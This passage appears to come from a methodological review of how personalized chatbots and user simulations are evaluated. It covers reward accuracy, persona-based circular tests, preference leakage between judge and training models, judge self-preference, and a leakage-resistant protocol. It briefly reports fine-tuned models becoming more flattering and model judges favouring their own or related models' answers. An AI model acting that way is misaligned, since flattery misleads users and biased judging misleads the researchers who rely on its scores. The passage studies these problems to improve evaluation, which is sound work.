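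On the Reddit summaries, for example, LoRe had a reward accuracy of 83 percent, and a simpler method with a small network for each user had 77 percent. When the methods were used to steer a chatbot, LoRe scored 81 percent and the simpler method between 50 and 55. However, the correlations are based on only about eight methods, and with eight, tau has a standard error of about 0.29 if the two measures are unrelated. Reward accuracy is an unsafe basis for choosing a method given these data, but a moderate relationship between the two measures could still exist.

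Policy accuracy still tests a model on existing answers. To test what a model writes, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the LaMP task in which a model writes titles for a scholar's papers. The preferred title is the author's own, and the rejected one belongs to another paper with a similar abstract. In an early version, a language model wrote the rejected titles, but a simple classifier could detect the language model's style, so a reward model could have scored well without learning any preferences.

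In the final version, a reward model can still often choose correctly without considering the author, by checking which title fits the abstract. This may be why the unpersonalized reward model reached 85 percent accuracy. Reward accuracy on Pref-LaMP is therefore weak evidence of personalization, and the benchmark is mainly useful for comparing newly written titles with the real ones.

Large differences in reward accuracy disappeared on that comparison. The table shows results for the largest chatbot, which has 7 billion parameters. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a generated title shares with the author's title.

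| Method | Reward accuracy | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 45.5 |
| Unpersonalized reward model | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| Average of small networks, one per user | 67.3% | 45.9 |
| Random examples from the author in the prompt | – | 47.4 |
| Similar examples from the author in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

LoRe's reward accuracy was 19 points lower than the unpersonalized model's, yet the titles generated with each were equally close to the real ones. Across all methods, the rank correlation (tau) between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative. Comparing each generated title with a single real one is a narrow test, since an author might have been happy with many others, but this limitation affects every method equally.

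Examples of the author's earlier titles worked best, and Rezk and colleagues recommend them over reward models for chatbots of this size. Their experiment can't show how much of the gain depends on the examples being the author's own, because Pref-LaMP has no control that uses similar records from strangers. In the earlier experiments on LaMP, such records provided part of the benefit.

Rezk and colleagues also show how a circular test can hide such failures. They had each reward model compare titles it had steered with unsteered ones. The unpersonalized model scored its own titles higher in 99.9 percent of cases, though steering raised ROUGE-1 by only half a point. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a separate benchmark with a similar name, checks whether the reward models that are best at choosing between answers also produce the best chatbots.

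Stored ratings can't settle whether users would like newly written answers, so Kirk and colleagues went back to PRISM's participants. Two years after the original study, 530 of them held new conversations with four versions of a chatbot without knowing which was which. One was an ordinary Llama model, and another received a description of the user in its prompt. The other two were fine-tuned on PRISM's ratings, one with the ratings pooled across all users and one with an additional set of learned numbers for each person.

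This design avoids most of the problems with stored pairs. The conversations were new, the judges were the people the models were meant to suit, and the two fine-tuned models had learned from the same ratings. Participants preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but they preferred the personalized one only marginally over the one trained on pooled ratings. Some participants' tastes may have changed in two years, which would shrink the lead. Fine-tuning also made the models wordier and more flattering, so the models had partly learned to give the longer, more agreeable answers that raters generally liked.

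## Tests with simulated users and model judges

PRISM's makers called people back once, after two years, but few research teams can do that for every new version of a chatbot. Most use one language model to simulate the users and another to judge the answers. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) reviewed 31 papers on personalization from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a leading conference on language technology. Eighteen used synthetic users and 17 used model judges, but only two included a study with the system's intended users.

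Researchers simulate users partly to save money. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026), which adapts fact-checking explanations to their readers, takes its training preferences from language models with reader profiles because collecting them from people at scale would be expensive. To protect privacy, *DeepPersona* (2025) offers synthetic profiles that let researchers test alignment without sensitive user data. The best reason to simulate users is control, because a researcher who invents a user decides what that user wants and can ask the same user about any new answer as often as necessary.

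### How the circle closes

Suppose a researcher wants to test a personalized chatbot without recruiting anyone. A language model writes a persona for Maria, who is 54, drives to work, distrusts the city government and likes short answers. The model then reads pairs of answers and marks which one Maria would prefer. The chatbot receives either the persona or some of the marked pairs, and writes new answers. A judge model reads the persona and scores how well the new answers suit Maria.

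The persona defines the simulated Maria, so preference labels that follow from it are true of her and are not in themselves a leak. Leakage occurs if the chatbot also receives the persona, which is then a target proxy for every preference in the test. Real people's descriptions of themselves are much less informative. In *Drift*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Turbo what PRISM's users had written about themselves and what they said they wanted from a chatbot. The model predicted their choices correctly about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

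The judge is a second source of inflated scores. If it checks for traces of the persona, a chatbot can score well by writing "since you drive to work" at the top of an otherwise ordinary answer. A third source is using the same model to write the chatbot's training answers, label Maria's preferences and judge the result. The chatbot may then score well for sounding like that model.

A test in which the researcher sets the user's preference can avoid these problems. Suppose the rule is that Maria, a simulated user, always prefers the shorter answer. The chatbot sees ten of her choices but not the rule, and the researcher then counts the words in its next answers. Success shows that the chatbot can infer a simple preference from choices, but not that real people have such simple preferences.

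### Three designs compared

Three published designs are circular to different degrees. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) built its simulated users from reward models. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) built them from census data and GPT-4. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label a dataset called Perspective, and compared it with PRISM.

| | PersonalLLM | PERSONA | Perspective |
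|---|---|---|---|
| The user | A weighted mix of ten reward models | Census facts plus details from GPT-4 | One of ten written personas |
| Source of the preferences | The same mix | GPT-4, which rewrites an answer to suit the persona | GPT-4 Turbo with the persona |
| What the tested system receives | Some of the user's choices | The persona, in the main tests | Some of the user's choices |
| Judge | The same mix | GPT-4 with the persona | GPT-4 with the persona, and a reward model trained on the labels |

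In PersonalLLM, user $i$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ the score

$$R^i(x,y)=\sum_{b=1}^{10} w_b^i\,\mathrm{RM}_b(x,y),$$

where $\mathrm{RM}_b$ is the score from reward model $b$ and the user's weights $w_b^i$ add up to 1. Zollo and colleagues collected eight answers from strong chatbots to each of 10,402 prompts, so that the simulated users would disagree about good answers instead of rejecting bad ones. They showed a small Llama model up to five examples from a user's record, had it answer a new prompt and scored the answer with that user's formula. The Llama model never saw the weights, so this is a fair test of whether a method can recover a hidden preference from choices.

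The model's answers also improved, however, when the researchers presented a user's least favourite answers as favourites. Zollo and colleagues point out that even those answers came from stronger chatbots than the one being tested. The gain over a prompt with no examples therefore reflects both personalization and a general lesson in writing good answers, similar to the lesson strangers' records provided in the experiments on LaMP.

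The users are also more alike than 1,000 random people would be. Zollo and colleagues drew the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random shares, with its parameter $\alpha$ set to 0.05. The expected sum of a user's squared weights is then

$$\frac{1+\alpha}{1+10\alpha}=\frac{1.05}{1.5}=0.70,$$

and the largest weight can't be smaller than that sum. Most users thus lean heavily on one of the ten reward models, and in a database of 10,000 earlier users, about 1,000 lean on the same one as any new user. Real customers don't come with so many near twins. Even so, borrowing examples from similar users improved only slightly on using the new user's own choices about unrelated prompts.

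To compare their simulated users with people, Zollo and colleagues had them answer OpinionQA's questions. The distribution of their answers was closer to the US population's than that of any language model in the original OpinionQA study. Variety alone may explain part of this match, as in the earlier tests on whole populations. Zollo and colleagues don't claim that their users behave like people. They compare their benchmark, PersonalLLM, to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in computer vision even though its tasks, such as telling apart 120 dog breeds, were artificial. The analogy is helpful but imperfect, because people supplied ImageNet's labels. PersonalLLM can support the claim that one method recovers mixtures of reward models better than another.

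PERSONA comes closer to being fully circular. Castricato and colleagues took basic facts for 1,586 personas from US census records, added personality traits and had GPT-4 fill in details such as lifestyle. This is more careful than usual. *Whose Personae?* (2025), a review of 63 studies with synthetic personas, found that only 22 explicitly discuss how representative their personas are. For each preference pair, GPT-4 answered a question from PRISM without the persona and then rewrote the answer to suit it. Castricato and colleagues assumed that the persona would always prefer the rewrite. When GPT-4 played the personas as the evaluator, it agreed 96 percent of the time, but this is mostly evidence that GPT-4 is consistent with itself.

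The pairs also contain a shortcut. The preferred answer is always a rewrite and the rejected one a first draft, so a reward model could learn to recognize rewrites and ignore the persona. Pairing a rewrite for one persona with a rewrite for another would remove the shortcut.

In PERSONA's main tests, the chatbot and the judge receive the same persona, and the judge decides whether the answer needs further revision to fit it. Without the persona, chatbots passed only about 5 percent of the time. Chatbots given the persona did best when they first summarized the parts that mattered for the question. These results can support the claim that a model can be steered to adapt its answer to a written description, but they can't show that it would discover a user's preferences, because the description already contains them.

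Castricato and colleagues had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas and choose between answers to ten questions. GPT-4's agreement with them was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People and GPT-4 evidently interpreted the persona descriptions in much the same way. But none of the participants was the person described, so the check doesn't show whether a real 54-year-old driver would have chosen the same answers.

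For Perspective, Kim and colleagues require this circularity, writing that "the data construction process and evaluation pipeline must be identical". That is sensible for measuring how well a method recovers a known preference. Their method, also called Drift, describes a user's taste as a weighted list of traits, such as "concise" or "emotional", and estimates the weights from a few dozen choices without being given the persona. After 100 examples, its answers beat those of the unsteered chatbot in 61 to 63 percent of comparisons, while the best rival method won 55 or 56 percent. The trained reward model and the GPT judge gave nearly the same result, but they are hardly independent, because the reward model was trained on the GPT judge's labels.

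Kim and colleagues also tested Drift on human preferences from PRISM, using six users with more than 50 pairs each and training on up to 40. Ordinary reward models were close to chance, while Drift remained useful. Reducing the number of traits hurt Drift's predictions somewhat more on PRISM than on Perspective, which they take as a sign that real preferences are more complex. They could not ask PRISM's users about newly written answers, so they offer only a few examples of those. The PRISM results support the claim that Drift can predict choices from little data, but only for six unusually active people. The evidence that it writes better answers for a user comes only from the personas.

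### When the judge also taught the chatbot

A chatbot can benefit from this circularity without seeing a persona if its training answers came from a model related to the judge. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways the model that wrote the answers and the judge can be related: they are the same model, one was made by fine-tuning the other or training on its output, or both belong to the same family, such as GPT.

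Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained small "student" models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. If $WR(i,j)$ is the share of comparisons that student $i$ wins when model $j$ judges, the preference leakage score for two teachers $i$ and $j$ is

$$PLS=\frac12\left[\frac{WR(i,i)-A_{ij}}{A_{ij}}+\frac{WR(j,j)-A_{ji}}{A_{ji}}\right],\qquad A_{ij}=\frac{WR(i,i)+WR(i,j)}{2}.$$

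If each teacher picks its own student as the winner 60 percent of the time, each student has a win rate of 60 percent with its teacher and 40 percent with the other judge. The average is 50 percent, and the score is 20 percent because 60 is 20 percent higher than 50.

The score measures how far two judges differ. With GPT-4o and Gemini as teachers and judges, it was 23.6 percent for one student model and 27.9 percent for another. With Gemini and Llama, it was 16.4 and 21.9 percent. With GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, but that doesn't prove that they judged fairly, because a preference that both judges share cancels out.

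The table shows how the score for GPT-4o and Gemini depended on the relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation to the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Descendant of the judge | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The score also depended on how the student learned. It fell to 5.2 percent when the teachers only chose between answers for the student to learn from, and to −2.7 percent when the student only saw a few of the teachers' answers in its prompt. A chatbot given only a persona in its prompt should therefore mostly avoid this leak, though it is exposed to the more obvious one.

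Li and colleagues also investigated what the judges respond to. The judges recognized their own students no better than chance, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time, so each had inherited a recognizable style. In a rerun with a newer Gemini as judge, rewriting the answers to remove stylistic traces cut the score from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. The leak was larger on subjective questions, which is a concern for tests of personalization, where almost every question is subjective. But Li and colleagues measured general answer quality, so the effect on scores for fit to a user may be larger or smaller.

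Follow-ups in 2026 mostly studied the simplest case, in which a model judges its own answers or a related model's. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judge preferred the related model by 5.2 to 11.0 points in nine of twelve combinations of judge and answering model. GPT-4o mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points but marked down those of an older GPT-4 by 7.0, and such exceptions make a general correction difficult. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on medical questions, all eight judges favoured their own answers, including judges whose answers ranked near the bottom.

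A judge could favour its own answers because they are better. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing models of similar ability, and finds that the bias shrinks in some cases but does not disappear. For an AI dental coach, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a practical check that compares each suspect judge with one from a model family unrelated to any of the tested models.

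### Model ratings beside human ratings

A judge from an unrelated model family can still misjudge what people want. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had three people and five language models rate the same pairs of answers. One answer in each pair was generic, and the other used facts about a real chatbot user that the raters had earlier marked as relevant to the request. On the five-point scale, 3 meant no preference and higher ratings favoured the personalized answer.

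| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with people's average |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

People rated 54.6 percent of the personalized answers no better than the generic ones. The average advantage of personalized answers was 0.18 points in people's ratings and 0.41 to 1.02 points in the models' ratings, or roughly two to six times as much. Llama's ratings had the highest correlation with people's but also inflated the average advantage the most, so a judge that ranks answers reasonably well can still greatly overstate the benefit of personalization.

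The correlations look worse than they are because the human raters also disagreed, with two raters' scores correlating at only about 0.33. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a fourth person would correlate with the average of these three at about 0.44. The three best models are a little below that, and Gemma and Qwen are far below it.

Some of the inflation comes from model judges' preferences. Several models gave higher ratings to answers that openly mentioned a fact about the user, whereas people were indifferent to such mentions. The more often a model made these mentions in its own answers, the more it rewarded them as a judge (a correlation of 0.90, but across only five models). Claude Sonnet 4.6 erred in the other direction and rated such answers lower.

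Adding more model judges may not help, because they share errors. In an earlier step, Zhang and colleagues asked people and models which facts about a user should influence an answer. People chose about 20 percent of the facts, and the models chose 40 to 60 percent. Agreement was 0.60 among the models and 0.43 among the people, but only 0.30 between models and people. A panel of models can therefore look more reliable than a panel of people even though its judgments differ from theirs.

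The human raters in that study judged on behalf of other people, whereas Balepur and colleagues asked users themselves. Their system, MyScholarQA, infers a researcher's interests from a set of papers, suggests ways to tailor a report and then writes it. In tests with synthetic users, a model judge preferred the personalized suggestions to generic ones 91 to 95 percent of the time. In an early trial, five real users liked both kinds about equally. All five did prefer the personalized reports, so personalization had some benefit.

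Twenty-one researchers then tried an improved version in 90-minute interviews. They rated 73 percent of its profiles, suggestions and reports satisfactory, but the interviews also revealed nine kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that overstated a user's expertise. Balepur and colleagues gave model judges examples from the interviews and had them predict the users' ratings. The judges never beat a rule that always predicts the most common rating. As with digital twins, a judge's high accuracy may reflect only the fact that most people are satisfied.

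### The same questions in real accounts

Researchers usually send each question to a chatbot with no memory of any user, while the product people use may draw on their earlier conversations. To measure the difference, Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025). The participants pasted 13 prepared questions into their own accounts and copied the answers back. The researchers also put the same questions to the same models many times through the API, without any user history.

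When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93 percent of the time without a user history and 35 percent of the time in real accounts. Answers varied more in the real accounts on all nine recommendation questions. Personal history may not explain the whole gap, because the chat products also have built-in instructions that the bare models lack. The study also didn't test whether the more varied answers suited the users. It does show that a test without user history can misrepresent the answers a product gives its users.

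Wang and colleagues also simulated users in three ways, preceding the question with random conversations from strangers, conversations relevant to the question, or a written profile. Only the profiles produced as much variety as the real accounts, and they often produced more. This excess variety resembles the exaggerated differences between groups that models produce from demographic labels. Wang and colleagues still recommend simulated users over tests with no user, provided researchers calibrate them against field data like theirs.

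### What simulation can establish

The best argument for simulation is that failure on an easy test is informative. A simulated user has stable preferences, never gets tired and can label thousands of answers. A method that can't learn such a user's preferences is unlikely to learn those of people who give 20 ratings and change their minds. The Drift comparison offers small-scale support for this. With little data, ordinary reward models did poorly on both the personas and PRISM's users. A method might fail only because the simulated users are strange, but predicting failure with people from failure with personas is still much safer than assuming that a method that works on personas will work on people.

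Simulation also lets researchers create situations that a small group of volunteers might never produce. *Persona Generators* (2026) describes a way to generate personas that cover the full range of opinion, including hostile ones, so developers can look for weaknesses before release. It recommends using them to supplement human participants, not replace them.

*PersEvalBench*, a benchmark of model judges, shows how to use a known truth without making the test circular. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) wrote 403 scenarios and set rules in advance for how the user's history should affect each answer. In one scenario, a user first insists on online events and later accepts a mix of online and in-person ones, so an answer that still offers only online events is wrong. The judges see the conversation but not the rule. People who also hadn't seen the rules agreed with 86 percent of them. When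 an answer ignored a preference it should have followed, people recognized the error 94.4 percent of the time, while the best model did so 63.9 percent of the time.

People could do the task, so unclear scenarios can't explain the models' poor results. The human audit also found that 12 of 100 sampled answers did not contain the error that the generating model was supposed to insert. Liu and colleagues corrected those 12, but at the same rate, about 36 of the 303 scenarios outside the sample would have the same problem.

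Shenfeld and colleagues developed their method on preferences generated by language models before testing it with people. On the simulated preferences, it did much better than the standard approach of fitting one reward model to everyone. With five choices from a new user, its reward model outperformed an ordinary one. People preferred the personalized answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67 percent of the time. This is direct evidence that people liked the results, but the personalized answers could have won partly because of changes that most users would welcome. Researchers could check this by also showing each participant an answer tailored to somebody else.

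## An evaluation protocol that resists leakage

Researchers can prevent most of these faults with little effort if they plan the evaluation before tuning a model. The protocol below has six steps, in the order a researcher would take them. Most of it comes from published work, and the table marks what is new.

| Step | From published work | Proposed here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim | Naming the aim and the population | Putting the whole claim in one sentence |
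| 2. List the inputs | Justifying each input | Counting filters and judges as inputs |
| 3. Split the data | Holding out people, questions, surveys or periods; searching for copies by wording | Searching by answers too, and removing related questions in stages |
| 4. Run comparisons | Each of the five comparisons | Running all five on the same cases |
| 5. Report the personal signal | Retest ceiling; resampling people and questions | Requiring both for every claim about individuals |
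| 6. Run a final test | Test data that a third party keeps | Scoring once and publishing the number of attempts |

### State the claim and list the inputs

The claim should fit in a sentence such as "Given 60 answers from a resident who is not in the training data, the model predicts that resident's answers on other subjects better than it would without the 60 answers." Testing this claim requires a new resident, test questions on subjects that the profile (the 60 answers) doesn't cover, and a baseline that uses the same model with an empty profile. Wu and Bodhwani also want every study to report how it recruited people, how it collected their judgments and how it obtained the model's answers.

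The researcher then lists every input the model receives and explains why each would be available in the claimed use. Kapoor and Narayanan accept an input only if it would be available in practice and is not a proxy for the outcome, and they allow one justification to cover a whole group of inputs. A single bad input can seriously distort the results. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) describes a model for predicting sepsis that the company Epic released to hospitals across the United States. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which doctors typically do after diagnosing sepsis.

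In studies of values and preferences, the list should include the profile, any population figures in the prompt, the records that a search program retrieved, the fine-tuning data and the date when the model's pretraining ended. It should also include any information that reached the test through the researchers, such as answers they looked at while adjusting a prompt, and should note whether a model judge was given the true answers before choosing which test cases to keep.

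### Split the data and remove near copies

Researchers should hold out whatever they claim their results generalize to. Unseen-person splits test claims about new people, and unseen-item splits test claims about new questions. A claim about a new construct requires removing every question that measures it from both the profile and the training data. A claim about another survey requires holding out the whole questionnaire, along with any core questions it shares with others, and a claim about the future requires a cut-off date. *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) combines two of these splits, reporting results for held-out questions, held-out populations and both together on the European Social Survey and an international survey of teachers. Researchers must make any split before they sort people into types or write summaries of them.

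Near copies, which match test items in content but not in wording, are hard to find. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for such copies. They then ran AI developers' usual filters on the copies they found, and no single filter removed more than 6.5 percent.

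A better procedure for surveys has four stages:

1. Search by wording. A program compares each test question with every profile and training question, both by shared words and by meaning, and lists the closest pairs.
2. Search by answers. Using only people outside the test set, the researcher calculates how strongly answers to each pair of questions correlate, and lists the strongest correlations, positive or negative.
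3. Read the listed pairs. A person or a model judge decides whether knowing someone's answer to one question would practically settle the other.
4. Remove related questions from the profile and training data in stages, starting with near copies and continuing with other questions about the same construct. Report the score after each stage.

Published cut-offs can help with the first search. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a system for checking factual claims, drops a training claim if its wording overlaps with a test claim by at least 70 percent or if their similarity in meaning is at least 0.90. For survey questions, setting a lower cut-off and reading more pairs is safer. Spiesberger and colleagues found that 60 to 85 percent of pairs with a similarity above 0.8 were real copies, so automatic deletion at that level also removes legitimate items. When checked against 190 pairs they had labelled by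 hand, their model judge caught at least 96 percent of the equivalent pairs but missed 17 to 30 percent of those that overlapped only in part.

The search by answers is needed because wording only partly predicts how people respond. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, compared similarity in meaning with similarity in answers for a 50-item personality questionnaire that 874,434 people had answered. Pairs with more similar meanings tended to get more similar answers, but the correlation was only 0.46. Statements describing opposite ends of the same trait had an average similarity in meaning of 0.58, almost the same as statements about different traits (0.57), although people answered them in opposite ways. A search by wording could therefore miss "Petrol is already too expensive" as a near copy of Maria's question about raising petrol prices. A search by answers would find it, because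 answers to the two are strongly negatively correlated.

Deleting every strongly correlated pair would also remove real links between attitudes, such as the one between views on climate policy and on guns, so somebody has to read the pairs.

Developers can remove near copies without losing much training data. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes two language models whose developers combined a search for identical text, a search by meaning and a model judge. They removed 20,671 training samples, about 0.09 percent, which matched 6 percent of the questions in the 30 benchmarks they checked.

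Removing copies of individual test items may not be enough to support a claim about other surveys. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but stayed flat on a related test, although Olmo scored close to chance there. When they included copies only at the rate they estimated for real training data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. The model had evidently learned something about the test that didn't carry over to other tests. Opinion surveys may behave differently from reasoning puzzles, but it is safer to hold out an entire survey before claiming transfer.

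### Run five comparisons

Every study of individuals should report the same five comparisons, on the same test cases.

| Comparison | How to run it | What a gain over it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Question average | Predict the average or most common answer for everyone | The model knows how people differ from the average |
| Unpersonalized model | Use the same model and training with an empty profile | The profile helps |
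| Shuffled person | Score each prediction against another person's answer | The prediction fits this person better than others |
| Matched record | Replace the profile with similar records from another user | It matters whose records they are |
| Simple regression | Predict from the same profile after training on other people's answers | The model adds something to a standard method |

Ahn and colleagues kept each person's own answer out of the question average by dividing people into five groups and predicting each group's answers from the averages of the other four. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues recommend tuning baselines as carefully as the new model, because a poorly tuned baseline makes any method look good. The average and the regression can't serve as competing methods for a question that nobody has answered, but they still show how much the model fails to capture.

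For ratings of chatbot answers, a reward model trained without user identities replaces the question average. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) provides another useful baseline, which tests whether superficial features give away the right answer. A program counts features such as negations, hedges and words, without access to the question. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, it separated true from false answers with 68.9 percent accuracy. On another test it did so almost perfectly, because false answers averaged 11.2 words and true ones 2.3.

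Namjoo and colleagues repair a benchmark by removing the worst pairs until the program's score falls below a preset limit. On TruthfulQA, this left 476 of 790 pairs. Preference data need a less drastic fix, because some users like short answers and removing those pairs would remove a real preference. Reporting the program's score as a baseline instead is enough to show whether a personalized model has learned more than a preference for length.

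### Measure the personal signal and its uncertainty

The headline result should be a measure of personal signal, such as de-meaned R², reported with a retest ceiling calculated from the same questions. It needs an uncertainty interval that accounts for the sampling of both people and questions.

Suppose 200 people answer 40 questions each. That makes 8,000 answers, but they are not 8,000 independent pieces of evidence. An easy question raises the score for all 200 people at once, and a predictable person raises it on all 40 questions. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance of an average over such data as

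$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{m_P V_P+m_Q V_Q+V_R}{N}.$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of answers, $V_P$ is the variance between people, $V_Q$ is the variance between questions and $V_R$ is the rest. The factor $m_P$ is the average number of answers that come from the same person as a given answer, and $m_Q$ is the number that concern the same question. In the example they are 40 and 200, so

$$\mathrm{Var}=\frac{V_P}{200}+\frac{V_Q}{40}+\frac{V_R}{8000}.$$

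Treating every answer as independent sets both factors to 1, which makes the interval too narrow. Owen found a factor of about 56,200 for films in over 100 million Netflix film ratings, so the usual calculation would understate the films' contribution to the variance by roughly that factor.

Owen's remedy is to draw a random sample of people and a random sample of questions, both with replacement, and keep the answers the sampled people gave to the sampled questions. Repeating this many times shows how much the result varies. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) gives an example: if a person is drawn twice and a question three times, that person's answer to that question counts six times. No resampling method is exactly right for such data, but this one slightly overstates the variation.

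Grouping related answers when calculating standard errors can change conclusions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. The standard error was 0.44 when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 when he grouped them by passage. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) studied how 2,700 invented biographies affected a model's answers to 116 survey questions. It reports that the large effect of ideology survived grouping by both question and biography, while several small effects of race and age did not.

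Ahn and colleagues computed their published intervals by resampling people but not questions, so the intervals suit claims about the questions they used but are too narrow for claims about questions in general. Having few questions also makes the usual corrections for grouped data unreliable. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, these corrections need about 50 groups. With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to give false alarms 5 percent of the time gives them 8 to 12 percent.

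Miller recommends judging a gain over a baseline by calculating the difference between the model's score and the baseline's on each case, then the uncertainty of the average difference. This usually gives a narrower interval than comparing two separate scores, because a case that is hard for one method is often hard for the other.

### Score the final test once

Trying several methods on the test data and reporting the best inflates the result even when no method is better than another. If a team tests nine equally good methods, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the best will look about 3 points better than it really is. Researchers should therefore choose their prompt, model and settings on separate validation data and score the final version once. If they change the model after a disappointing result, they need new test data.

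The final test set should be private, or so recent that no model could have trained on it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that in prediction competitions, an independent organizer withholds the test answers until the competition ends. A research team can get similar protection by publishing its predictions before a survey takes place, as the Baltimore study did. Reporting the number of attempts lets readers judge how much selection occurred.

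### An invented audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A study reports that a language model "captures the values of individual residents" of a city because it predicts their answers with 78 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. 1,200 residents answered 100 yes-or-no questions, and the researchers used 60 as the profile and 40 as the test. They fine-tuned the model on 1,000 residents' answers to the profile questions, then tested it on all 1,200. Before scoring, a model judge read the true answers and removed the 30 percent it rated out of character.

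An auditor first restates the claim that the model can predict a new resident's answers from their profile, on subjects the profile doesn't cover. The auditor then checks the list of inputs and finds that the judge saw the true answers. Searching for near copies, the auditor finds that most test questions have a paraphrase or another question about the same construct in the profile. Only 200 of the 1,200 residents are new to the model.

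The auditor corrects these faults one after another and repeats the five comparisons after each correction. For the matched-record control, the auditor replaces each resident's profile answers with those of another resident of the same age, sex, education and district. The table shows the model's accuracy and its lead over each baseline in percentage points.

| Test (invented numbers) | Accuracy | Question average | Empty profile | Shuffled person | Matched record | Regression |
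|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 78% | +10 | +12 | +14 | +11 | −2 |
| Related questions removed | 72% | +4 | +6 | +7 | +5 | −2 |
| Known people also removed | 69% | +1 | +3 | +4 | +2 | −5 |
| Judge's exclusions also restored | 64% | +1 | +3 | +4 | +2 | −3 |

Removing the related questions lowers accuracy by 6 points and cuts the lead over the question average by more than half. Restoring the excluded cases lowers accuracy by another 5 points but leaves most of the leads unchanged. The judge had excluded unusual answers, which are hard for every method, so its selection inflated the baselines' scores as well as the model's. The size of each drop depends on the order of the corrections because the leaks overlap, so the auditor should also report the effect of correcting each fault alone.

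The lead of 2 points over the matched record rests on 200 people and 40 questions. Suppose the model and the control differ in whether they are right on 30 percent of answers, and that the lead varies with a standard deviation of 5 points between people and 6 points between questions. The 95 percent interval then depends on what the auditor treats as random:

| Method | Interval for the 2-point lead |
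|---|---|
| Every answer independent | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| People resampled | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| People and questions resampled | −0.3 to 4.3 |

Only the last interval applies to claims about new questions, and it includes zero. If the other leads vary in the same way, the model's lead over an empty profile is between 0.7 and 5.3 points, and its lead over the question average could also be zero.

Finally, 100 of the new residents answer the test questions again three weeks later, and 80 percent of their answers stay the same. On all cases, the model reaches 80 percent of people's consistency and the question average reaches 79 percent. Dividing the study's 78 percent by the retest figure would have made the model seem 98 percent as accurate as people, but it would have compared selected cases with unselected ones. De-meaned R² falls from 15 percent in the published test to 1.5 percent after the corrections,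 against a ceiling of 56 percent.

The evidence shows only that a new resident's answers improve the model's predictions of that resident's views on other subjects, by about 3 points over having no profile. It doesn't show that the model captures individual values, or even that a resident's own answers help more than those of a demographically similar neighbour. If the city has already asked some residents a question, it should use the regression to predict the other residents' answers. If it hasn't, the model may be the best tool available, but only for a rough guess.

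### Model info sheets and REFORMS

Two published checklists cover much of this protocol. Kapoor and Narayanan's model info sheet contains 21 questions. The first five identify the paper, and questions 6 to 8 cover the scientific claim and the population it applies to. In questions 9 to 17, researchers argue that the test data stayed separate from the training data, accounting for duplicates, related cases and every step of preparation, modelling and evaluation. In questions 18 to 20, they argue that the test data represent the cases the claim is about, and in question 21 they justify why each input is legitimate. Kapoor and Narayanan applied the sheet to the four faulty papers on civil war and found that it would have exposed every type of leakage in them.

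REFORMS is a broader checklist. Nineteen researchers from several fields agreed on its 32 items, which fall into eight modules: study goals, reproducibility, data quality, preprocessing, modelling, leakage, metrics and uncertainty, and generalizability. The leakage module has three items, but others cover baselines, model selection and uncertainty intervals. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* explains that the checklist also targets errors of interpretation, such as recommending a medical model for clinics that differ from those where researchers tested it.

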